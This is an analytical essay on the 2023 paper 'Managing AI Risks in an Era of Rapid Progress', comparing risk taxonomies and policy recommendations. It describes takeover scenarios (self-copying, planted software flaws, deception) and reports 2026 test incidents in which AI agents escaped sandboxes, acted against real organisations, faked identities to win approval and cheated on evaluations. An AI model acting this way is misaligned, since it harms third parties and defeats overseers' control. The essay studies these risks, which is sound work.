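# "Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress" (October 2023): one policy agenda for misuse, concentration of power and autonomous AI

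## The paper, its authors and its occasion

*Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* is a paper by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and 22 other researchers on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and what companies and governments should do about them. They released it on 24 October 2023, eight days before an international summit on AI safety opened at Bletchley Park in England. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (2023), a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, called it a "consensus paper" in an announcement with the same title. The text fills less than four pages and is followed by 59 references.

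"Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress" begins with how fast AI was improving. In 2019 the language model GPT-2 could not reliably count to ten. Four years later, related systems could write software and generate photorealistic scenes. Technology companies had the cash to scale up their largest training runs by a factor of 100 to 1,000, and AI was already helping programmers to build more AI. Bengio and colleagues conclude that people must take seriously the possibility that general-purpose systems will outperform humans in many critical domains "within this decade or the next". They do not claim to know the date, and they concede that the systems of 2023 still lacked important abilities. They argue for acting early because of this possibility and because they think societies respond slowly. Climate change took decades to acknowledge and confront, and they warn that for AI, decades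 could be too long.

"Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress" proposes a single programme for very different dangers: terrorism and large-scale crime, automated warfare, surveillance, widening inequality, and autonomous systems that people can no longer stop. It calls on companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. It also calls on governments to build institutions that can inspect the most capable systems and set standards for them, and to be ready to license or pause the development of exceptionally capable ones. The individual proposals were familiar. TIME reported on the day of release that they "do not break new ground" and closely resembled the most popular measures in a May 2023 survey of experts.

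### The authors

Three of the 24 had won the Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computer science: Bengio, of the Université de Montréal and the Mila institute; Hinton, of the University of Toronto, who had left Google that May to speak freely about the dangers of AI; and Andrew Yao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Stuart Russell of Berkeley is co-author of a standard textbook on AI. Most of the others were also computer scientists, but the list included the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, a Nobel laureate in economics, and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. The last two names are Jan Brauner of Oxford and Sören Mindermann of Mila, who are marked as having contributed equally.

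All but one of the authors gave a university or an academic institute as their affiliation. Seven worked in Canada, five in the United States, four in Britain, four in China, two in Israel and one in Germany. The exception, Ashwin Acharya, worked at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. The four in China were Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and Lan Xue of Tsinghua, and Qiqi Gao of the East China University of Political Science and Law. On 31 October the Center for Human-Compatible AI announced, in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, that Bengio, Yao, Russell and Zhang had also convened scientists from China and the West that month at Ditchley Park, an English country house. The group called for joint research and policies against unacceptable risks. The paper and the meeting are good evidence that some senior Chinese academics shared the concern about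 AI risks, but much weaker evidence of the Chinese government's views.

One co-author, commenting under an online copy of the paper, said that one reason for working on it was that top academics from China and the West had written it "with no participation from industry". Russell made a similar point to TIME, describing the paper as "reasonably free of influence from vested interests". It is fairer to say that nobody signed on behalf of a company, since several co-authors had industry ties. Pieter Abbeel, a Berkeley professor, was also co-founder, president and chief scientist of the robotics company Covariant.ai. Zhang was a former president of the Chinese search company Baidu, according to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. Shai Shalev-Shwartz was chief technology officer of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, and Gillian Hadfield had been a policy adviser to OpenAI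 until 2023.

### Two earlier statements, and a summit

The October paper was the third prominent statement by AI experts in 2023, and the absence of companies stood out in comparison with the first two.

The first was *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter of 22 March 2023 from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with global catastrophic risks. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The institute had counted 27,565 signatures by 5 May, and the total later passed 31,000. Bengio, Russell and the entrepreneur Elon Musk signed the letter. Harari was another prominent backer, according to the institute's newsletter.

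The second was a single sentence published on 30 May by the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit. It called "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority, alongside other "societal-scale risks" such as pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, counted more than 350 signers on the first day. They included Hinton and two of the people building the technology, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Dario Amodei of Anthropic also signed.

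The March letter made a demand that many researchers would not endorse, and the May sentence offered no programme. Abbeel had signed neither. He told TIME that the October paper's cautiously optimistic tone fitted his own view better than the more alarming tone of the earlier letters. "If we do things right", he said, "we can be very optimistic about the future". His case suggests that the paper gained at least some support by describing what to do and leaving room for a good outcome, though it is only one case. But the paper also names human extinction as a possible result.

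Russell told TIME that the paper differed from the earlier letters because its audience had changed. Governments now understood that the risks were real and were asking AI researchers, "What is to be done?" The paper was meant as an answer. Russell was plainly right about Britain. Five days before the paper's release, Milligan and Deutsch (2023), in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable*, reported that Sunak wanted the nations at the summit to agree that AI could do "catastrophic harm". Other governments' responses were more mixed. China's rules for AI chatbots had come into force in August, while the European Union was still negotiating its AI Act. In the United States, the White House had obtained voluntary commitments from 15 leading developers, but Congress was a long way from passing a law.

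The occasion for the paper was the AI Safety Summit, planned for 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, Buckinghamshire, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* introduction. The government's five objectives began with a shared understanding of the risks of "frontier AI" (roughly, the most capable systems of the day) and a process for international collaboration on its safety. The government limited the agenda to two kinds of risk. The first was misuse, such as a "bad actor" using new AI capabilities to help carry out a biological or cyber attack. The second was loss of control over advanced systems that people would want to keep in line with their values and intentions.

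Bengio also had a part in these preparations, as one of eight experts who commented on *Frontier AI*, a UK government discussion paper for the summit, although the panel did not endorse its contents. The discussion paper covered societal harms as well as misuse and loss of control. The summit's focus was narrower, and in one respect much narrower than that of the October paper, because the UK government spoke of misuse "by non-state actors", which leaves out anything states might do with AI.

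### What the main terms mean

Misuse, in the broad sense that suits the October paper, is harm done by people who deliberately use an AI system for crime, terrorism, war, manipulation or repression. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a system that makes pandemic pathogens widely accessible. They also mention automated warfare and pervasive surveillance. Governments are the most likely to use AI for those two purposes.

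Concentration of power means that a few companies, states or people gain outsized control through AI. The phrase never appears in the October paper. The nearest wording is in a single sentence, where the authors warn that AI could cement global inequities and worsen warfare, manipulation and surveillance "in the hands of a few powerful actors". They present such actors as a circumstance that makes these harms worse, and do not discuss how the actors would gain their power or who might take it from them. It is reasonable to read a concern about concentrated power into the passage, but that reading is partly an inference.

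Autonomous AI means systems that can plan, act in the world and pursue goals with little human direction. The authors did not think such systems existed in a strong form in 2023. They give the example of GPT-4, which was not autonomous, but developers had quickly adapted it to browse the web, design and execute chemistry experiments, and operate other software, including other AI models. Developers can therefore make a model that only produces text part of a system that acts, without training a new model from scratch.

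Alignment is the task of making an AI system pursue the goals that its developers or users intend. Bengio and colleagues wrote that nobody knew how to do this reliably where complex values are at stake. One difficulty they list is that a more capable system is better at exploiting weak oversight, for instance by producing false but compelling output. If the people who check a system's answers reward whatever looks right to them, training will favour answers that look right, even when they are wrong. Alignment in this sense does not prevent misuse, because a system that pursues its user's goals is dangerous if the user is a terrorist.

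Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop autonomous AI systems. In one of the authors' examples, a system avoids human intervention by copying its algorithms across servers around the world, as a computer worm does. They feared that the loss might be irreversible, unlike an ordinary malfunction, where an operator can still switch the system off and repair it.

Frontier AI means the few most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. The authors had in mind systems trained on billion-dollar supercomputers. They wanted the closest scrutiny for these systems, while sparing small and predictable models and academic research. GPT-4 was a frontier system in 2023 but no longer is.

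### Press coverage and versions

Reporters emphasized different parts of the paper. TIME stressed extreme risks, citing large-scale crime and terrorism as an example. The Next Web's *'We may irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI,' warn top academics* (2023) led with loss of control. Common Dreams' *Tech Experts Warn Humanity Must Act Now to Avoid 'Societal-Scale' Damage* gave equal prominence to "ongoing harms". Mukherjee's Reuters report, *Governments, firms should spend more on AI safety, top researchers say* (2023), opened with the proposal to spend one-third of research budgets on safety. Each account fairly describes part of the paper, which covers so many dangers that a reader can treat any one of them as its main point.

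Several outlets also mistakenly called the document a letter, including TIME, which corrected the error on the day of publication. The distinction is small, but it affects how to read the text. The 24 people named are authors answerable for an argument and its references, whereas someone who signs an open letter may agree with little more than its main demand.

Press quotations from the paper need some care, because at least one is not in the released text. Mukherjee quoted a sentence saying that governments should "mandate that companies are legally liable" for foreseeable and preventable harms from their frontier systems. In its released form, "Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress" asks regulators to hold frontier developers and owners "legally accountable" for such harms, which is close in meaning but adds owners. The most likely explanation is that reporters had seen an earlier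 draft. More than one version was certainly in circulation, since another copy, with the same argument under a different abstract, calls the work a "short commentary". The sentence may instead come from the policy supplement issued alongside the paper. The Center for Human-Compatible AI quoted a passage from that supplement that lists rapid job displacement among the coming risks, a harm the paper itself does not name.

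The authors kept revising the paper after its October release. They posted a revision to the preprint server arXiv on 12 November 2023, after the summit, and the journal *Science* published a peer-reviewed version on 20 May 2024 as *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024). The wording of some recommendations changed between versions. The list of authors had also grown to 25, with the addition of the computer scientist Trevor Darrell, by the time the University of Oxford (2024) publicised the *Science* version ahead of the next AI summit, in Seoul. Kahneman, who had died in March, remained on the list.

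## The authors' case for treating the dangers together

Bengio and colleagues make most of their case in "Societal-scale risks", a passage of about one page that runs from social injustice to human extinction. They move from one danger to the next without marking the boundaries. Only some of the steps depend on each other, so it helps to examine them separately.

### From social injustice to extinction

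The authors warn that AI systems, unless carefully designed and deployed, could amplify social injustice, erode social stability, weaken the shared understanding of reality on which societies depend, and enable large-scale crime or terrorism. None of these harms requires autonomous AI. An unfair hiring tool causes harm even when it works as the employer intended, and a terrorist can use a chatbot that only answers questions.

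The authors next link harms such as global inequity and surveillance to "a few powerful actors", but do not explain why a few actors would make these worse. One of their sources for the sentence, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside of the Center for AI Safety, offers a partial explanation. Advanced AI needs data centres, computing power and data, which few organisations have in quantity. A totalitarian government has also, until now, needed millions of citizens willing to help it control the rest, but with AI it could manage with far fewer.

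Bengio and colleagues write that autonomy could amplify "many of these risks" and create new ones. They offer little argument for the amplification, but it gets some support from their earlier points that AI systems can act faster than people and that operators can run millions of copies of them. For example, a criminal who no longer has to recruit skilled accomplices can attempt more crimes. It is harder to see how autonomy would worsen discrimination, which needs only a biased system and an institution that trusts it.

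The new risk is that highly autonomous systems will pursue undesirable goals, whether someone sets those goals maliciously or developers create them by accident. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a malicious case, ChaosGPT, an agent that somebody built on GPT-4 a month after the model's release and instructed to "destroy humanity". It collected research on nuclear weapons and posted some tweets, but was too weak to do more. Accidents can happen because nobody knows how to align AI reliably with complex values. Even well-meaning developers may build systems with unintended goals, especially if they skimp on safety testing and human oversight to win a race.

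Once an AI system has an undesirable goal, people may fail to contain it. The authors point out that computer worms have long been able to spread and avoid detection, and that AI is improving at hacking, social manipulation, deception and strategic planning. A future system could gain people's trust, acquire money, influence decision-makers and form coalitions with people or other AI systems. It could insert security flaws into software it helps to write, then exploit them to control the computers behind banks, supply chains and armed forces. In open conflict, it could threaten to use autonomous or biological weapons.

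Bengio and colleagues say only that a system with a mistaken goal would use these strategies as "a means to an end". Hendrycks and colleagues explain why, using Russell's example of a machine told to fetch coffee. The machine cannot fetch the coffee if somebody switches it off, so staying on is useful even for that trivial goal. Money, computing power and influence are similarly useful for almost any goal. Their argument about power-seeking has three premises: people will have strong incentives to build powerful agents, imperfectly controlled agents will be easier to build than perfectly controlled ones, and some of the imperfect ones will seek power. They call these premises "plausible but not certain", which seems right.

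The October paper adds that AI systems may not need to scheme for influence if people hand it to them. As autonomous systems become faster and cheaper than human workers, companies, governments and militaries might have to deploy them widely and check their decisions less, or lose to competitors who do.

By either route, people could irreversibly lose control of AI systems. The authors write that large-scale cybercrime, social manipulation and the other harms could then "escalate rapidly". This could lead to a large-scale loss of life and of the biosphere, and to the marginalisation or extinction of humanity.

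The authors connect misuse and loss of control in two ways. Malicious people are one source of dangerous goals in AI systems, and a system that nobody controls could cause the same harms as misuse. The first connection is more convincing, because a person who releases a destructive agent may be no better able to recall it than anyone else. Nearly every step in the reasoning contains a "could" or a "may", and the authors attach no probabilities. Some parts of the argument don't depend on the others. A reader who thinks that machines will never pursue goals of their own can still accept the warnings about terrorism and surveillance. Rejecting the idea of a scheming machine also leaves the argument about competition unanswered.

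### How two taxonomies divide the dangers

The authors also write that present and emerging risks often share "similar mechanisms, patterns, and solutions". That sentence contains at least three independent claims. The first is that the dangers have common causes, above all rapid progress and a race between developers. The second is that they draw on common capabilities, such as hacking, which could serve both a criminal and a runaway AI system. The third is that common remedies would reduce several dangers at once. This does not follow from the first two, because dangers with the same causes and capabilities can still need different responses.

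Two taxonomies from June 2023 help test the claims about causes and capabilities, because both separate dangers that the October paper groups together. Hendrycks and colleagues sort catastrophic risks by their source. Malicious use has an intentional cause. An AI race is a cause in the environment, because competition pushes people to deploy unsafe systems against everyone's interest. Organisational risks are accidents in the laboratories that build and run AI, which the authors compare to Chernobyl and the Challenger disaster. "Rogue AIs" have an internal cause, the difficulty of controlling a technology more intelligent than its makers.

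The other taxonomy, in Critch and Russell's *TASRA* (2023), sorts societal-scale harms by who is accountable for them. Russell was working on this finer division of the risks four months before he co-signed the joint agenda. He and Critch ask a series of yes-or-no questions, starting with whether the technology had an identifiable group of makers. They then ask whether the makers expected a major effect on society, expected a substantial risk, intended harm, and acted for a state. Each "no" leads to its own type of risk, and a "yes" to every question leads to "state weaponization". The method comes from safety engineering and guarantees that every case fits one of the types. Critch and Russell concede that this doesn't guarantee the types are useful, since sorting harms by whether they happened on a prime-numbered day of the month would also cover every case.

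The October release cites Hendrycks and colleagues but not *TASRA*. In the November 2023 revision, Bengio and colleagues cited *TASRA* in the sentence about competitors forcing each other to hand decisions to AI.

The table shows where some typical cases fall. Their placement is partly a matter of judgement, particularly in the last column, which depends on what the makers knew.

| Case | Bengio and colleagues | Hendrycks and colleagues | Critch and Russell |
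|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorists use AI to design a pathogen | Criminal or terrorist activity | Malicious use | Criminal weaponization |
| A government uses AI to watch its citizens | Surveillance by powerful actors | Malicious use | State weaponization |
| Somebody releases an agent with a destructive goal | Undesirable goal, from malice | Malicious use | Criminal weaponization |
| A developer's agent acquires an unintended goal | Undesirable goal, by accident | Rogue AI | "Worse than expected", or "willful indifference" if the developer foresaw it |
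| A dangerous system leaks from a laboratory | No separate step | Organisational risk | "Bigger than expected" |
| Firms hand decisions to AI to keep up with rivals | Influence "freely handed over" | AI race | Diffusion of responsibility |

The most important difference concerns accidents, where Bengio and colleagues treat unintended goals as one problem and Hendrycks and colleagues separate a laboratory's failings from the difficulty of the science. A laboratory with an excellent safety culture may still not know how to align its system, and a well-aligned system is still dangerous if thieves can steal and retrain it. Critch and Russell also distinguish developers who did not foresee a harm from those who foresaw it and carried on for profit. The October paper describes "well-meaning developers" who may neglect safety testing to win a race, but some of them would fit better in Critch and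 Russell's category of willful indifference.

Critch and Russell also separate criminals from states. The October paper comes close to this. It mentions crime and terrorism in one sentence and warfare and surveillance in the next, but its phrase "a few powerful actors" could mean governments, companies or both. Hendrycks and colleagues put criminals and governments under one heading, then distinguish "bottom-up" misuse by citizens from "top-down" misuse by those in power. This distinction is worth keeping because a government that misuses AI also makes the laws about misusing it.

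Neither taxonomy improves on the October argument in every respect. *TASRA* has no category for rogue AI, because all its questions are about the makers of AI, and a reader mainly concerned with loss of control will find the subject spread across several types. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that *TASRA* also does not explicitly consider omnicide, the killing of all humans.

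Hendrycks and colleagues warn, as the October paper does not, that some of the catastrophes they describe are incompatible with each other. They do not say which, but an obvious pair is permanent dictatorship and loss of control. A dictator who rules through AI needs systems that obey, which loss of control rules out. Bengio and colleagues list dangers of both kinds side by side. Working against both is reasonable because nobody knows which is coming, but a reader who is nearly certain of one must think the other very unlikely.

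### Shared causes

In the October paper's argument, the AI race between companies and countries bears mainly on accidents and loss of control. It tempts developers to skip safety tests and pushes institutions to hand decisions to AI. Bengio and colleagues compare the racers to manufacturers who release waste into rivers to cut costs and leave society to deal with the consequences.

The race to develop AI is less directly linked to misuse. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a company that spends less on information security because of competitive pressure, after which one of its systems leaks and someone with malicious intent obtains it. In this example, the race makes misuse possible but doesn't motivate it. Hendrycks and colleagues also describe a military race that makes AI weapons more powerful and more autonomous, so that a later loss of control kills more people. Both examples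 are hypothetical, though they involve ordinary mechanisms.

The race to develop AI explains very little about injustice. In one of Critch and Russell's stories, scientists release an algorithm that predicts facts about people, and employers use it to reject applicants who are likely to be arrested. Some of those rejected cannot find work and turn to theft. The police use the same algorithm to choose whom to investigate, so they arrest more unemployed people, and those arrests feed the next round of predictions. This cycle doesn't require a race, and it could continue even if progress stopped on the day the algorithm was released.

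It is less clear how an AI race would affect concentration of power. If one company or country won decisively, it would have extraordinary power. A close race between several strong competitors may have the opposite effect, because each limits what the others can do. "Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress" does not discuss which outcome is more likely.

Rapid progress is a more plausible common cause, and the evidence of it has become much stronger since 2023. In a December 2025 overview of its work, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimated that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete without human direction was doubling every eight months, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. In 2026 AISI reported that the doubling had sped up and that recent models had exceeded its earlier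 trends. It then spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network that was its hardest hacking test so far, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so at the first attempt, as Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported. The October paper's warning that the pace of progress "may surprise us again" was correct at least in this field, where it surprised the specialists whose job was to measure it.

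Progress does not bring every danger at the same time, however. The newest system could escape its developer's control before anyone outside the company has used it. Criminals usually have to wait until they can get access to a model and evade its safeguards, so misuse depends on how quickly capabilities spread as well as how quickly they advance. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, shorten the wait. AISI found in 2026 that two leading open models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*, AISI thinks open-weight models with abilities comparable to the Astra models' may appear in 2027.

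### Shared capabilities

The claim about capabilities is easiest to test with hacking. Bengio and colleagues put it first on their list of skills that would make a runaway system hard to contain, ahead of social manipulation, deception and strategic planning. A criminal gang could use all of these skills. Fraudsters and organised criminals already gain trust, acquire money and influence officials.

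AISI announced the Zero Energy results on 1 December 2026. The simulated company does sensitive commercial research, and its network had strong protections and no deliberately planted way in. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the institute told the models to gain administrative control of the research part of the network and gave them no further guidance. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. An unrelated technical fault ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run early. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in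 its earlier simulated networks.

Eight months earlier, the best result on a much easier network had been far less consistent. In April, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a weakly defended network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

The test is clearly relevant to misuse because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so it approximates what an attacker could do with an unguarded model of the same ability. But it has significant limits. Help Net Security reports that the network had automated protection but no human or AI team responding to the attack, that it was small and unlike most companies' systems, and that a setup error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. Peter Haigh of the National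 Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cyber defence agency, said the results did not prove that AI could reliably compromise any hardened organisation. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

The test is also relevant to loss of control, because nobody guided the models between the objective and the result. A system that can find its own way through a protected network could, in principle, do so for a goal its operator did not choose. OpenAI's definition of "Critical" cyber capability fits both dangers because it does not depend on where the goal comes from. A model reaches that level if it can develop attacks on many hardened real-world systems "without human intervention", or can plan and carry out novel attacks given only a high-level goal.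 Before Astra's release, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached this level.

Both dangers therefore involve the same capability, but misuse also requires a malicious person with access to the model, while loss of control requires a system that acts against its operators' wishes and can get past their defences. Zero Energy tested neither of the conditions for loss of control, because the models did what AISI asked and no defenders were trying to stop them.

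Other findings from 2026 bear on whether systems act against their operators' wishes. By December 2025, AISI had found early signs of capabilities linked to autonomy but no harmful spontaneous behaviour in the models it tested, according to Computer Weekly. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all its evaluations of cyber capabilities. The same month, an OpenAI agent escaped an isolated test environment and breached the AI company Hugging Face, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents caught in new breaches when tested*.

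In August, AISI's *Incident Report* disclosed that agents in one of its cyber tests had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent wrote malicious code and invented online identities to persuade a real person to approve it. The person refused, and AISI found no real-world harm. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) adds that one agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents, and later agents found and used what it had left.

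These events resemble the October paper's predictions about gaining human trust and forming coalitions with other AI systems, but the match is not exact. Bengio and colleagues describe systems that use undesirable strategies to advance undesirable goals. In AISI's test, the strategy was undesirable but the goal was legitimate, to complete a cybersecurity challenge set by the institute. Nobody had told the agent to deceive, and AISI described the deception as "a by-product of pursuing the task". The agents showed no sign of seeking power for their own purposes, which is better news than the paper's scenario, but the result is also more worrying because it suggests that a harmless goal can be enough to produce harmful behaviour.

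There are also less alarming explanations. AISI had given the agents internet access and disabled some of their safety filters, and it is still unsure when they understood that they were acting in the real world. Similar confusion was clearly a factor in three incidents that Anthropic found in a separate review of 141,006 of its cybersecurity test runs. In each, a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation. The models' instructions wrongly stated that they had no internet access. Help Net Security reports that the models responded differently to signs that the targets were real. The oldest recognised that its target was real and continued. Mythos 5 also recognised this, but then went back to believing it was in a simulation. The newest, a research prototype, concluded that the target was real and stopped, though later than Anthropic would have liked.

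In September, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had, so that sequence does not establish that the problem is fading as models improve. The evidence so far suggests only that capable agents sometimes use hacking skills for purposes nobody authorised, and that newer models are not consistently better or worse in this respect.

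According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI thinks that the ability to carry out cyberattacks increasingly emerges as a by-product of general improvements in autonomy and programming. If so, a developer that wants only a better programming assistant will also produce a model that is better at hacking, and will unintentionally increase both dangers.

The claim that the dangers share underlying capabilities is strong for cybercrime and loss of control, but weak for the social harms with which the October paper begins. Government surveillance depends as much on cameras, records and police as on the ability of any AI system. Discrimination usually results from a system's faults, so more capable AI might even discriminate less.

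### Control without a takeover

Shared capabilities also matter little on the route where people hand over control. A system can gain control this way without hacking or deceiving anyone, as long as it is faster and cheaper than the people it replaces. The October paper gives this route a single paragraph and says that AI systems "may not need to plot" for influence that people hand over freely. Bengio and colleagues were slightly more confident in the November 2023 revision, where they wrote that such systems "will not need to".

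Critch and Russell had already told this story at greater length. Competing firms adopt software that helps managers and soon replaces them. Firms that insist on keeping people in charge cannot match their rivals' prices and go out of business. The automated firms increasingly trade with each other, until they form a "production web" that can run without people and has no commercial reason to protect human well-being. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on the web for their basic needs. Critch and Russell cite the 2010 "flash crash" as a real precedent for harm without a culprit. Trading algorithms from many companies interacted and took more than $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes. The crash supports the claim that nobody need be to blame, but people were able to reverse the damage, so it leaves open whether such a loss could be permanent.

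*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) later gave the fullest version of the argument. David Krueger co-wrote both that paper and the October 2023 one. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests for two reasons. First, people steer these systems deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy. Second, the systems depend on human work and thought, so they have an incentive to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and content. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has always been present.

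In the United States, wages and other payments for labour have made up around 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for around 70%. If AI does most of the work, people lose their main source of income, and companies have less reason to produce what people want. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to give its citizens a say. Efforts to resist these changes in one area would meet pressure from another, because companies that profit from replacing people could use their wealth to influence politics and public opinion. People might grow richer while their share of influence shrinks. In a more severe outcome, AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, and they struggle to meet basic needs.

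Gradual disempowerment doesn't require a rogue system or a coordinated attempt to seize power. It could happen even if each AI did exactly what its owner wanted. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not sufficient, and that gradual disempowerment calls for substantially different research and policies. This complicates the argument of the October paper, which moves directly from the handover of control to escalating cybercrime and manipulation, as though the two led to the same outcome. When control is lost gradually, there may be no crime to detect and no moment when control visibly disappears. Gradual disempowerment also differs from concentration of power as people usually understand it, because even the owners of the AI companies may eventually lose their influence.

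*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of scenarios of this kind, points out that they all assume technological progress continues without interruption while people lose their influence. That assumption is open to doubt, because people who lose their jobs and political weight might strike, riot or vote for bans long before they become powerless. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that people could notice the problem and still be unable to coordinate against it, particularly when anyone who holds back loses to those who do not.

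The authors argue from incentives and historical comparison, and they say research is still needed on how to estimate the degree of disempowerment. Labour's share of income stayed stable through a century of earlier automation, which can also count against their argument. They answer that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and people could move into more complex work, whereas AI may compete with people in nearly all intellectual work at once.

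## Which recommendation answers which risk

Bengio and colleagues group their recommendations into research and governance rather than by risk. They come closest to grouping them by risk when they write that national and international rules should "prevent recklessness and misuse". In their argument, recklessness by developers leads to accidents and loss of control, while misuse is a fault of users. Neither word covers concentration of power, because a company can test its systems carefully, refuse to serve criminals and still become dominant.

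A recommendation answers a danger if it removes something the danger depends on. Misuse depends on a malicious person having access to a capable model, loss of control depends on a system being able or inclined to defy its operators, and concentration of power depends on a few actors controlling capable systems that others lack. The table shows the results of this test for the 21 recommendations in the October paper, counting each research area separately. Several of the placements are debatable.

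| Recommendation | Dangers it answers | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Spending a third of AI research budgets on safety and ethical use | Loss of control, misuse | It pays for the five research areas in the next rows |
| Research on oversight and honesty | Loss of control | People must be able to catch a system that produces false but convincing answers |
| Research on robustness | Loss of control, misuse | Systems must behave predictably in new situations and resist inputs that attackers design |
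| Research on interpretability | Loss of control | Engineers who understood a system's inner workings might find a goal that its behaviour conceals |
| Research on risk evaluations | Loss of control, misuse | Either danger can come from an ability that nobody noticed in time |
| Research on emerging challenges | Loss of control | It covers systems that feign obedience or exploit weaknesses in shutdown mechanisms |
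| Expert national institutions that can act quickly | Loss of control, misuse | Somebody must write, update and enforce the other rules |
| International agreements | Loss of control | Countries have less reason to skip safety work if their rivals accept the same limits |
| Light rules for small, predictable models and academic research | Concentration of power | Small developers and universities can keep working without large legal departments |
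| Registration of models | Loss of control, misuse | Officials know which models exist and who answers for each |
| Protection for whistleblowers | All three | Employees may know of a hidden danger or of an abuse by their own managers |
| Incident reporting | Loss of control, misuse | Officials can learn from a near miss or an early attack |
| Monitoring of model development and supercomputer use | Loss of control, concentration of power | Officials can see who is training the largest systems before those systems are finished |
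| Access for regulators before deployment | Loss of control, misuse | Testers can find a dangerous ability before the public has it |
| Safety standards that depend on capabilities | Loss of control, misuse | Requirements rise with the harm a model could do, whatever the cause |
| Liability of developers and owners | Loss of control, misuse | Companies that must pay for harm have a reason to prevent it |
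| Licensing of development | Loss of control, misuse | A government can refuse a project that lacks adequate controls or security |
| Pausing development | Loss of control, misuse | Researchers gain time to build protections |
| Access controls | Misuse | Malicious people cannot use a model they cannot reach |
| Information security against state-level hackers | Loss of control, misuse | The same barriers can stop a thief and hinder a model from copying itself out |
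| If-then commitments | Loss of control, misuse | Companies can set red lines for either danger |

Loss of control appears in 19 of the 21 rows, misuse in 15 and concentration of power in three. The count ignores how well each measure works, and another reader could reasonably move several entries. It would be hard to add many for concentration of power, though, and even those three are generous. The authors justify the light rules as protection for research and low-risk uses, and the monitoring as a source of insight into AI development, without mentioning power in either place.

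### Money and research

*Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* describes spending one-third of a company's or public funder's AI research budget on safety as "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities". If the other two-thirds all went to capabilities, safety would get only half as much, but this would still be a very large change. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* cites an estimate that only 1 to 3% of AI publications concern safety. Publications are an imperfect guide to spending, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much.

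The paper does not define spending on "ethical use". A company could count a spam filter or an audit for racial bias towards its third, so the amount spent on the problem of control would depend on an accounting rule that nobody has written. The vagueness has one advantage for readers who care most about present harms, because it leaves room for work on discrimination, which none of the five research areas mentions.

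Most of the research areas concern systems whose behaviour people cannot trust or fully see. Robustness also matters for misuse because it covers adversarial inputs, which are text or images designed to make a system misbehave. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an AI email assistant that follows hidden instructions in a message and sends the user's private data to an attacker. Users also write "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Better robustness would make both kinds of attack harder, even if no AI system ever developed a goal of its own.

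### What governments would know

Bengio and colleagues want governments to have "comprehensive insight" into AI development and cite *Frontier AI Regulation* as one source for how to get it. Its 24 contributors included Hadfield and several employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The paper compares mandatory reporting on AI with American securities law, which requires companies to publish financial information quarterly and annually.

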